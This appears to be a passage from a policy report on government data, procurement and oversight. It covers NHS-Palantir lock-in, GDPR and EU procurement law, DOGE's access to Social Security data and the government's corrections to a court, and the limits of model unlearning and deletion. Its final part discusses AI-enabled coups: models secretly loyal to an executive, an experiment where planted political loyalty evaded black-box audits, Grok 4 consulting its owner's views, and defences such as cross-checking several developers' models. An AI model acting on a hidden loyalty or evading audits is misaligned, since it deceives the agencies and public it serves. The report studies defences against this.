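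The timetable is tight as well. Frith expects the new procurement to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. A July start would leave the NHS about three months to move to a new system before the contract ended, while with a start after September the contract would end before the procurement did. The original terms allow two more one-year extensions, up to March 2031, and by early 2029 ministers may find it hard to refuse them.

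NHS England had written most of the standard protections against lock-in into its contract, including a short first term, data export and terms for migration. These gave ministers the right to leave, but nobody had a replacement ready when they could use it. In September, DAUK (2026), a doctors' association, was still asking the government to show how portable the system was.

### When a processor becomes a controller

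The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data for them. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. In the NHS contract, Palantir is a processor, and NHS England (2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft as Palantir's subprocessors.

A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. It must keep the data secure, bind its staff to confidentiality, get permission before bringing in subprocessors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends. These duties come from the law as well as the contract, so a regulator can fine the processor directly, by up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

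If a European tax agency hires an AI developer to summarise case files, and the developer also uses the files to train its commercial chatbot, the GDPR treats the developer as a controller for that second use. The developer then needs its own lawful basis, normally has to inform the taxpayers, and needs a specific exemption for any health data. It has almost no chance of meeting all these requirements, and the maximum fine doubles to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Deleting the original files might not be enough. In December 2024 the board of European data protection regulators said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators can in some cases order the erasure of the model itself. The American Privacy Act does not clearly address this problem.

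Regulators have enforced the distinction against a public buyer. In March 2024 the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, which follow a parallel regulation, found that the European Commission's licence for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect or why. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft tightened the terms.

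The GDPR protects people. It does not cover a rival's price list, or what the engineer learned about the tax agency's faulty software.

### European procurement law

The EU's 2014 directive on public contracts requires authorities to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest among staff who can influence an award. An authority may exclude a bidder if no less intrusive measure would remedy the conflict. A company that helped to prepare the purchase, as Alder did, gets more protection than in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Fabricom* (2005) that a country cannot bar such companies automatically and must let them show that their earlier work gave them no unfair advantage.

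This suits a market with few experts, because Alder could advise and still compete. But officials must judge whether a scoring scheme favoured the company that wrote it, which would have been hard with Alder's test. The American rule, which generally bars whoever writes a work statement from the contract, is cruder but easier to apply.

### Reducing dependence on American suppliers

Europe worries about American technology partly because Washington could cut off access to it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A month later, one of its French executives told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities. The June 2026 export-control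 order against Anthropic showed that Washington can also cut off access to an AI model.

The EU's most practical response is the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It lets cloud customers switch supplier on no more than two months' notice and bans switching charges from January 2027. But in the earlier example of the $1 assistant, none of the agency's switching costs was a fee to the supplier. The Act's requirements for open interfaces could make rebuilding connections cheaper, but would do little to reduce the cost of retraining and testing.

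Governments are also changing what they buy. In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services and set criteria for sovereignty, such as who controls the provider and which country's laws bind it. France said in January 2026 that its officials would move from American video-call services to a state-built one by 2027. The Next Web reports that France has been replacing Palantir with a domestic rival. Buying a local product may not be enough. A British replacement for Palantir could still run on Amazon's servers, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that models that look like alternatives can depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

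Sovereignty tests also share the blind spot of American facility clearances, so a European billionaire who owned a European AI developer would pass.

### What each system has that the other lacks

European data protection law covers foreigners as well as citizens, and a regulator can investigate an agency or its supplier without waiting for an injured person to sue. British conflict-of-interest rules cover ministers, while the American statute, § 208, exempts the president and vice-president. Britain also has a body that can advise a former minister to delay taking a job, and American law has no equivalent.

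The United States is stricter with individual officials. An official who works on a matter that affects her own shares risks prison, and anyone can request a copy of a waiver of that rule. The federal AI contract clause also protects records of how officials use a model, which often contain no personal data and so fall outside the GDPR. US courts also make more evidence public, as they did in the unions' lawsuit against OPM. By contrast, the British public has only NHS England's account of what Palantir's three administrators have done with their access.

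## How violations are found and what can be undone

Most people never learn that an official has improperly read their file, so they can't complain, and someone else has to find the misuse. In the United States, that is usually an official watchdog, an employee who goes to Congress or the press, or a lawyer with a court order.

### Who can look

| Body | What it can do | What it lacks | Since January 2025 |
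|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | See their own agency's records and subpoena its contractors' documents | Power to stop what they find | Trump dismissed about 17 in one evening |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audit most agencies for Congress and sue for records | Power to enforce its recommendations | Its head's 15-year term ended in December 2025 and an acting head took over |
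| Congressional committees | Subpoena documents and witnesses | A way for the minority party to issue subpoenas alone | The president's party has controlled both chambers |
| Office of Government Ethics | Review senior officials' financial disclosures and advise agencies | Its own investigators | Trump dismissed the director, then gave the job to his veterans secretary and later his trade representative as a second post |

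By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing an inspector general. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken this law, but she did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. In October the White House budget office withheld money from the council that serves all the inspectors general, and several of their websites went offline.

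The Social Security Administration (SSA) had only an acting inspector general in February 2026. That month, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) reminded the acting inspector general of a request from the previous November to review a whistleblower's claims. Peters, a Democratic senator, told the acting inspector general that she had "so far failed to initiate meaningful oversight". In March, the inspector general's office opened an investigation into a second whistleblower's complaint and notified four congressional committees.

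GAO is harder for a president to pressure because it works for Congress. It turned away a DOGE team in 2025. House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half, but Congress kept its funding roughly level. GAO has been auditing DOGE's access to data, according to The Washington Post (2026).

How quickly an agency answers depends a good deal on who asks. On 27 January 2026 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote jointly to SSA about DOGE, and Bisignano (2026), the commissioner, replied within two weeks. The watchdog group American Oversight used public records law to request officials' emails, including any that mentioned thumb drives or "god-level" access. It received no documents and sued in November, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*.

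Insiders can get around all of this by reporting what they know, though at some risk to their careers. In early 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers from retaliation. People who know that a contractor has defrauded the government have a stronger incentive to come forward, because the False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Journalists also depend on insiders. For *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), ProPublica spoke to dozens of them and interviewed Leland Dudek, the Social Security Administration's former acting chief, for 15 hours.

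### The Social Security case

The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds bank details, tax information and medical histories on nearly everyone in the United States. In early 2025 career officials resisted DOGE's demand for full access and resigned. Dudek took over the agency and granted it. Three organisations with seven million members between them, led by the public employees' union AFSCME, sued on 21 February.

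On 20 March Judge Ellen Hollander barred DOGE from systems holding personal data and ordered it to delete the data it had (Associated Press, *Federal judge blocks DOGE from accessing Americans' personal Social Security data*). Her longer-lasting injunction of 17 April let DOGE staff see data stripped of identifying details after training and background checks (CBS News, *Federal judge imposes new restrictions on DOGE's access to Social Security data*). The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 6 June over the objections of three justices, so the limits were in force for about eleven weeks.

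Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint that August. He said DOGE staff had copied Numident, the file on everyone who has applied for a Social Security number, to a cloud server without the usual security checks. He also said SSA had violated the March order, according to a letter from Garcia (2026), a Democratic congressman.

On 16 January 2026 the government filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record", which a lawyer for AFSCME sent to the appeals court (Swift, 2026).

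| What SSA told the court in March 2025 | What it disclosed in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| It had complied with the order of 20 March | A DOGE team member searched Numident on the morning of 24 March, and the team kept its access until about noon |
| DOGE's central office never had access to its record systems | On 3 March a team member copied a senior DOGE adviser on an email with an encrypted file, which probably held about 1,000 people's names and addresses |
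| The team's work was to detect fraud, waste and abuse | A team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a group that wanted to overturn election results in some states |
| No commercial servers were integrated with its systems | From 7 to 17 March the team shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company that SSA had not approved for the purpose |

SSA maintains that its statements about the central office and commercial servers were accurate, and it has found no evidence that the advocacy group received any data. It referred two possible breaches of the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity, to the Office of Special Counsel. Vladeck, a law professor, counts six material misstatements in the government's case, five from SSA officials and one from a Justice Department brief.

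On 9 April, while the court's limits were in force, SSA also gave one DOGE team member a call-centre login that allowed access to personal data. It withdrew the login on 11 June, five days after the Supreme Court lifted those limits. SSA doesn't know whether he looked at any personal data.

SSA found most of this by reviewing its own records, which the agencies that PwC, McKinsey and Boeing misled never managed to do. It could tell that the last Numident search took place at about 9:30 in the morning. But its records show only what happened on its own systems, so SSA can't determine what its staff sent to Cloudflare or whether the files are still there. It also can't open the encrypted attachment.

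The second whistleblower's complaint is more serious but less certain. It alleges that a former DOGE software engineer, who left SSA for a government contractor in October 2025, told colleagues that he had Numident and the agency's file of deaths. He allegedly had at least one of them on a thumb drive and planned to share it with his new employer. The Privacy Act and contract terms would forbid such a transfer, but nobody has publicly substantiated the claim.

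On 10 April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, cancelled Hollander's injunction by nine votes to six in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. A different majority of nine judges, three of whom had also voted to cancel the injunction, held that people can sue over unauthorised access to their data even if nobody misuses it. Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a psychiatric patient's journal, and wrote that it "matters a great deal" who in the office reads it. The ruling also overturned part of *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, in which a panel of the same court had doubted that such plaintiffs could sue.

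The appeals judges decided on the evidence Hollander had in April 2025, so the government's later corrections didn't count, though Heytens, writing for himself and two others, called them "alarming". Seven of the nine judges who cancelled the injunction told Hollander she could consider new evidence. She had refused discovery in 2025 while the appeal was pending, but within days of the ruling she ordered it, requiring the government to hand over documents and give sworn answers. She explained the order in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026).

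In the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026), the government replied that the case was moot because SSA no longer had a DOGE team, and that the plaintiffs had sued over access, not misuse. Hollander (2026) rejected the motion on 26 June, so discovery remains open. No court has yet decided whether DOGE staff defied the limits.

### Stopping access, and paying for it

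A court grants an early injunction only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that the court can't repair later. Heytens and two other judges reasoned that the harm here could be repaired, because the plaintiffs might eventually win damages or an order to destroy the data "or work derived from such data". They relied on a record showing that only eleven DOGE staff, all inside the government, had access. If copies were sent to Cloudflare or taken out on a thumb drive, a later order might not reach them.

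Damages are hard to win under the Privacy Act, which allows them only for "intentional or willful" violations. The Act sets a minimum of $1,000, but the Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that a person must first prove some actual damage. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Court limited actual damage to financial loss. The plaintiff, a pilot, could therefore recover nothing for his distress after the Social Security Administration shared his file and other officials learned he had HIV.

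In March 2026, a Washington judge let a proposed class action over federal employees' records proceed, and in August the judge refused to reconsider (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*). Suppose one member of the proposed class is a payroll clerk who paid $150 for credit monitoring when she heard about DOGE.

A person suing over her government file must prove that an agency disclosed it to someone with no right to see it. Judge Cote's holding in *AFGE v. OPM* that giving access counts as disclosure helps her, but other judges don't have to follow it. She must also prove that the agency acted wilfully, which means more than carelessness. The agency must have had no grounds for thinking its conduct was lawful, or must have flagrantly disregarded people's rights. The government can point to the appeals judges in *Bessent* who thought similar access was probably lawful.

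Her $150 expense may count as a financial loss, which would raise her award to $1,000, while a colleague who only lost sleep would get nothing. But she must also show that DOGE caused the expense, and hackers may already have stolen her file in the 2015 OPM breach. The judge must also find that the class members' shared questions outweigh individual ones, such as each person's financial loss. Victims of the 2015 breach settled for $63 million in 2022, but only those with out-of-pocket losses could claim.

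Taxpayers would pay any award, because the Act allows suits against agencies but not against the officials or companies that benefited. An official who knowingly makes a disclosure the Act forbids can be prosecuted, but the maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine. Anti-hacking law adds little. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not committed computer fraud, because he was allowed to use the database. An engineer whose agency gave her a login could make the same defence. Any prosecution would also depend on the Justice Department, which rarely prosecutes conflicts of interest.

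The government has more power over a company through its contracts. An agency can terminate a contract for a serious breach, and it can debar the company, which bans it from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. But agencies can make exceptions for suppliers they need. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space units over the stolen Lockheed documents and moved about $1 billion worth of launches to Lockheed. It still gave Boeing some launches, and it lifted the suspension after about 20 months.

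### Why access is hard to reverse

A court can order officials to delete a file, but someone first has to know where every copy is, which is an obstacle to the deletion order the unions want in the OPM case. An injunction also binds only the parties and people acting with them, so making a company delete a copy it received innocently might require a separate lawsuit. No order can make the engineer in the tax agency forget what they learned about its faulty software.

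Deleting data from a trained AI model is harder still. Training adjusts billions of parameters a little for each piece of text, so no particular set of them holds one person's file. The sure way to remove the file is to train the model again without it. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). A developer splits its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a file, it retrains only the model that learned from that file. But each model learns from a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it weaker, and developers don't build their largest models this way.

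Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but this often hides the information without removing it. In 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues found that a short round of further training on small amounts of loosely related text could bring back supposedly forgotten material.

### Orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has avoided these problems by ordering companies to destroy whole models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a by then bankrupt political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

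Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had trained on photos from users it had misled about the feature. It said it had already replaced the model with one that used none of those photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built with data its diet app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face-recognition models and to tell outside companies that held its images to do the same.

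These were specialised models, which cost little to replace compared with a large language model. The cases also depended on how companies had treated their customers. The FTC has no such authority over a federal agency that gives a developer its records, although it might act against the developer. A court could use the remedy Heytens described, since a model trained on unlawfully obtained records is arguably work derived from them, but nobody has tested that argument against an AI developer.

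Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, so the regulator depended on the company's honesty, as the Australian Treasury had depended on PwC's. To check independently, an inspector would need the developer's records of which files went into each training run. Searching those records for digital fingerprints of the government's files would find exact copies but miss reformatted or summarised ones.

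The inspector would then have to trace the models derived from the original, including versions fine-tuned for customers and smaller models trained on its answers. Each would have backups, perhaps on several companies' servers. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them. Questioning the finished model is no substitute for inspection because, as with planted canaries, finding no trace of the data is only weak evidence that it wasn't used.

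Few judges would order a developer to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if improperly obtained government records made up only a small share of its training data. They would be even more reluctant if the agency the records came from now used the model to process claims. The agency would probably have to keep using it until the developer had trained a replacement.

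## What advanced AI changes: access and the concentration of power

An agency that can't process claims without a developer's model has replaced part of its staff with software that the developer trained. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI came to do most of a state's work, a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The paper is about systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills a coup needs, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

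"AI-Enabled Coups" gives three reasons for concern. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could all obey one leader. An AI system could be secretly loyal to a particular person or group. And a few people could have AI capabilities that nobody else has. The paper's main concern is with executives of leading AI developers, heads of state and military officials. The safeguards in American law are weakest for these people, since security clearances don't restrain an ambitious owner and the federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, exempts the president.

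### Why leaders have needed other people

A leader who gives an unlawful order needs soldiers to carry it out, officials to do the paperwork and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and within hours legislators had got into the building and voted to end martial law.

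This check often fails. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when other units didn't intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Something similar happened on a small scale at the Social Security Administration in 2025, when career officials resisted DOGE's demand for full access and resigned. DOGE got the access anyway, but the agency's chief data officer later reported what he had seen. An AI agent in the same job would have granted the access in seconds and told nobody, unless its developer had trained it to report such requests.

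American officials have also become easier to replace with other people. Caputo describes *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Congress can no longer protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. The administration has also reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. Both changes can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president but not the officials who stall. People will make the same argument for AI staff that follow orders.

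### An AI workforce that obeys one person

The developer of an AI system that does official work has to decide how the system should weigh the law, its agency's rules and its superiors' instructions when they conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots obey an illegal order. This could happen without anyone planning a coup when the army buys the robots, because leaders have ordinary reasons for wanting obedient systems and few people insist on careful design when war seems close.

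A developer that supplies models to the government can influence these priorities before any official sees the product. If its models draft decisions and answer legal questions in twenty agencies, one training choice affects all twenty. A company leader who also holds a government post, as Musk did in 2025, could influence both what agencies ask for and what the company builds.

There is good evidence that officials increasingly rely on AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. But an official who uses an assistant can still refuse an order, and no state has replaced a whole agency or fighting force with AI. It is still conjecture that governments will go that far, and that they will make the systems obey one person.

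### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model would appear to serve the agency that bought it while advancing someone else's interests. In Forethought's account, the danger starts inside the developer, where AI systems already help to build their successors. An executive who controlled those systems could have them make the next model loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until a loyal model was in use at an agency or in an army. At present this would be hard to hide, because training a leading model takes many people and some of them would probably notice. As AI takes over their work, fewer people will be able to notice.

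An experiment supports part of this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician in certain conversations. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed this loyalty, but a check of the training data caught it.

Evidence from real products is thinner. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches what users reported in July 2025 about Grok 4, which searched for Musk's opinions on subjects such as immigration. xAI said the model had tried to match its maker's views, and changed the model's instructions. Users could see the searches, so the loyalty was not secret, and nobody has shown that anyone intended it. The case shows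 that a model can favour its owner without being instructed to.

The more dangerous kind of secret loyalty is still hypothetical. A model with it would recognise opportunities to help its principal and pursue them over months, in situations nobody had specified. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to do this but might develop them soon. Models now work alone for much longer than they did a year ago, so their judgement may not hold for long.

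Privileged access would make such a loyalty harder to find. A developer that had helped write the government's tests, or had staff on leave working in the testing office, would know what officials look for. If its model passed, officials would learn much less than if the developer hadn't known what to expect.

### Capabilities that only a few people have

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI capabilities. Rising costs and faster AI-driven research could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Within each company, fewer people would have full access, because developers restrict dangerous capabilities and AI takes over researchers' jobs. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, and staff would find it hard to refuse.

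Access to some AI capabilities is already restricted. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities. This was a sensible way to keep those abilities from criminals, but it also meant that a private company chose who would have them.

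Government data could make such an advantage much larger. The engineer who spent six months learning how the tax agency's software fails would help an ordinary company win a contract. If her employer also had an unreleased model that was very good at breaking into software, the company could use her knowledge to direct the model to the agency's weak points. Someone with government files on most of the population could use a model that was unusually good at persuasion to tailor a political message to each voter.

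There is no public evidence that anyone has combined state data with a restricted model in this way. The nearest known case is the DOGE team member's "Voter Data Agreement", and the Social Security Administration found no sign that any data was shared. The idea that AI could plan a seizure of power better than any human strategist is more speculative.

### Learning the state's weak points from outside

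The access described so far requires a contract, a government post or a login. Developers whose models find software flaws don't need any of these, because governments use much the same operating systems, web software and encryption as everyone else.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the effort, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. In October Anthropic merged the project with a programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

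Anthropic also keeps a public count of the flaws its models find. The security firm VulnCheck's review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), put the count at 37,966 in early November. Of these, 7,349 were public and Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. More than 30,000 findings were therefore known only to Anthropic and whoever it had told privately.

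Many of these findings may be worthless. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without Anthropic updating its records. But even if only half of the unpublished findings are real, Anthropic knows of about 15,000 flaws that the public doesn't. There is little sign of damage so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two.

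A flaw in a cryptographic method matters more than a flaw in a single system, because one method can protect millions of systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* publicly described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

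In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" encryption standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

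Three days earlier, the government had urged organisations to move to the new standards as soon as possible, and eight technology companies had backed that advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, and the critical ones sooner. They know which algorithms are weak and can deal with those first, while a hospital or foreign ministry has only the general advice. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the two companies and American officials knew before everyone else was warned.

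The companies probably handled this well. Naming the algorithms would have told attackers where to look, and telling the government early gave it time to prepare. But they acted by choice, because the laws on records, officials' finances and purchasing don't apply to what a company discovers by itself. Secrecy rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, which generally excludes such a discovery. Knowing about a flaw and choosing whom to warn are generally lawful, although breaking into a system is a crime. EU law comes closer to covering these discoveries. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, though only in the manufacturers' own products.

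Congress could require developers to report serious flaws to the government, but that would give officials unrepaired weaknesses to exploit. China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the state since 2021, and Microsoft has suggested that this helped Chinese state hackers. American agencies have an internal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws they find or keep them for spying, and outsiders rarely learn the result. A better law would also make the developer tell whoever maintains the software or encryption standard, set a deadline for warning the public, and require the developer to log which of its staff can see each finding.

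### Buying from several developers

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers. Their contractors should also use models from different developers, because if three drone makers all design their software with the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could pass into the software of all three.

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that if one developer's model is secretly loyal to that company's chief executive, its rivals' models probably aren't, because he would have had to infiltrate those companies too. An agency can therefore check the models against one another by giving several of them the same task and looking at where their answers differ.

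Suppose an agency uses three models to assess 10,000 bids a year from ten suppliers of similar size. The other two models outvote the first on 800 bids because of honest differences in judgement, and the first model's outvoted assessments favour each supplier about 80 times. If the first model is secretly loyal to one supplier's owner and tilts another 50 assessments his way, the count for his company rises to 130. Chance alone would rarely push it above about 105. The agency could therefore detect a problem even if each assessment looked reasonable.

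The comparison wouldn't catch a model that misbehaved only on the one contract that mattered, because a single suspicious case wouldn't stand out among the 800 honest disagreements. It also wouldn't help much if one developer got so far ahead that its rivals' models couldn't judge its work, which the essay rates as more likely than not. Checking would also become unreliable if the same person or state had compromised several developers.

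The agency has to pay for three sets of answers, security reviews and connections to its own software. A small agency might not be able to afford that, but the Pentagon could, since it has already approved eight companies for its secret networks.

### Auditing models for secret loyalties

Forethought wants auditors, preferably from outside the company, to see a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that trained it. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports this, since the training data revealed what questioning had missed. Auditors could also test for loyalty to particular people. The essay on secretly loyal AIs estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and 500 to 2,000 others with inside access. A list that short is manageable, although auditors in the experiment who knew the politician's name still missed most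 of the loyalty.

Such an audit would give outsiders a developer's most valuable secrets, so the auditors would need restrictions similar to those on anyone else with privileged access. It could also delay a model's release. The main weakness is that the developer supplies the records. PwC and McKinsey kept damaging facts from the governments they advised, and an executive who had planted a loyalty in a model would have a strong reason to leave out the relevant files.

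After an audit, the agency can compare a digital fingerprint of the model it receives with one of the model the auditors examined. A match shows that nobody changed the model in between, but not that the audit was right. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences, including these audits, significantly underdeveloped. They doubt that market pressure will produce good defences, so they want the government to fund research and to have private security firms try to corrupt leading models.

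### Limits on what officials can tell a model to do

An agency could also buy models that refuse certain orders from its own officials. Forethought proposes that government AI follow the law, refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and never serve a party's interests. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so large operations would need approval from several officers.

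Splitting command in this way would slow an army down, perhaps at the worst moment. Rules for a constitutional crisis would also be hard to write, because a president and a court might disagree about what is lawful and the model would have to side with one of them. A model that refused too readily would obstruct an elected government, and the refusal would reflect a company's judgement, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. A determined leader could also replace the model with a more obedient one.

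Caputo's proposals would at least make such a replacement visible. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect amended the rule the model applies, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for changing a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. The proposals would suit benefit claims and licences much better than military operations, which courts seldom review.

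### AI for courts and legislatures

Legislators and judges can't supervise an AI-assisted government if they can't follow what it does. Government already produces more than they can read. Caputo describes a recent change to one American air-quality limit that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. A model could help a congressional committee search a record like that for weak assumptions with little effort. Forethought goes further and proposes giving lawmakers from all the major parties access to AI that is good at strategy, so that a president's advisers don't have better tools than the people who oversee them.

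Each additional user of a powerful model creates another way for someone to steal or misuse it. Forethought therefore wouldn't share military capabilities widely, and it would give hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems. Congress and the courts would also probably have to buy from the companies they are supposed to oversee, so a secretly loyal model could mislead them too. And no model can analyse records that an agency withholds. The Social Security Administration took ten months to correct what it had told a judge about DOGE's access, and the court would not have found the errors with better software.

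Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It answers that a leader can't change some of them alone, such as a supplier's contract terms, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. The second point is plausible, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic weakens the first.

### The bills in Congress

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

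| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or outside use | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

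All three would bring in outside testing, which could include a search for secret loyalties if the evaluators' standards called for one. The SAFE AI Act fits Forethought's argument best. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and internal use is where a loyalty could start to spread. The act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which would keep in place some of the people who might notice tampering.

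However, most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and CAISI is still very small. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so some audits may begin without a new law.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues is about how companies build and release models. It doesn't mention government purchasing from several developers, limits on what officials can tell a model to do, or AI tools for courts and Congress. These measures would fit better in procurement law, the annual defence bill and Congress's own budget.

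The power to block dangerous models could also be misused. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, so a secretary could use this power to punish a developer that had refused a request from the president. Letting developers appeal quickly to a court, and requiring the secretary to give Congress written reasons for each block, would make such retaliation harder.

### Objections

Rival developers limit what any one of them can do. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, so if either had kept quiet, the other could still have warned the government. This is evidence against the idea that one company will hold a decisive secret. But rivals expose one another only when they have a reason to. In December the two companies agreed to withhold the same details, and although they had good grounds, outsiders couldn't have checked whether they did.

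Governments are also far stronger than companies, as the June export-control order against Anthropic showed. An AI executive who defied the government today would face police, courts and an army that don't answer to him. That will remain true as long as those institutions can work without his company's models, but an agency that relies on one developer to run its investigations would struggle to investigate that developer.

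Forethought's list of people who might seize power also includes heads of state, and a government's power over companies doesn't help if the head of state is the one seizing power. Developers can then be a useful check by refusing to supply what an official wants, as Anthropic did. But a company's owners can drop its limits on what it will supply whenever they like, and voters have no say.

If the government kept developers out, it would lose their expertise and could also concentrate power. If the state built its own models instead, a few officials could control them, with no rival models for comparison. Forethought warns against a single national AI project for this reason, though it grants that one project might be more secure and reduce the pressure to race.

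The argument also depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in several fields and on governments deploying it widely, so it may never apply. American elections still change who holds power, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Most of the proposed safeguards would be worth having anyway. For example, buying from several developers reduces lock-in, and audits could find ordinary faults as well as loyalties.

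The rule that several officers must approve large operations by autonomous weapons is harder to justify on other grounds, because it has military drawbacks and mainly guards against a coup. An army could reasonably wait to apply the rule until it had many such weapons. But it would need to write and test the rule before then, because commanders are unlikely to accept a new limit on their authority during a war.
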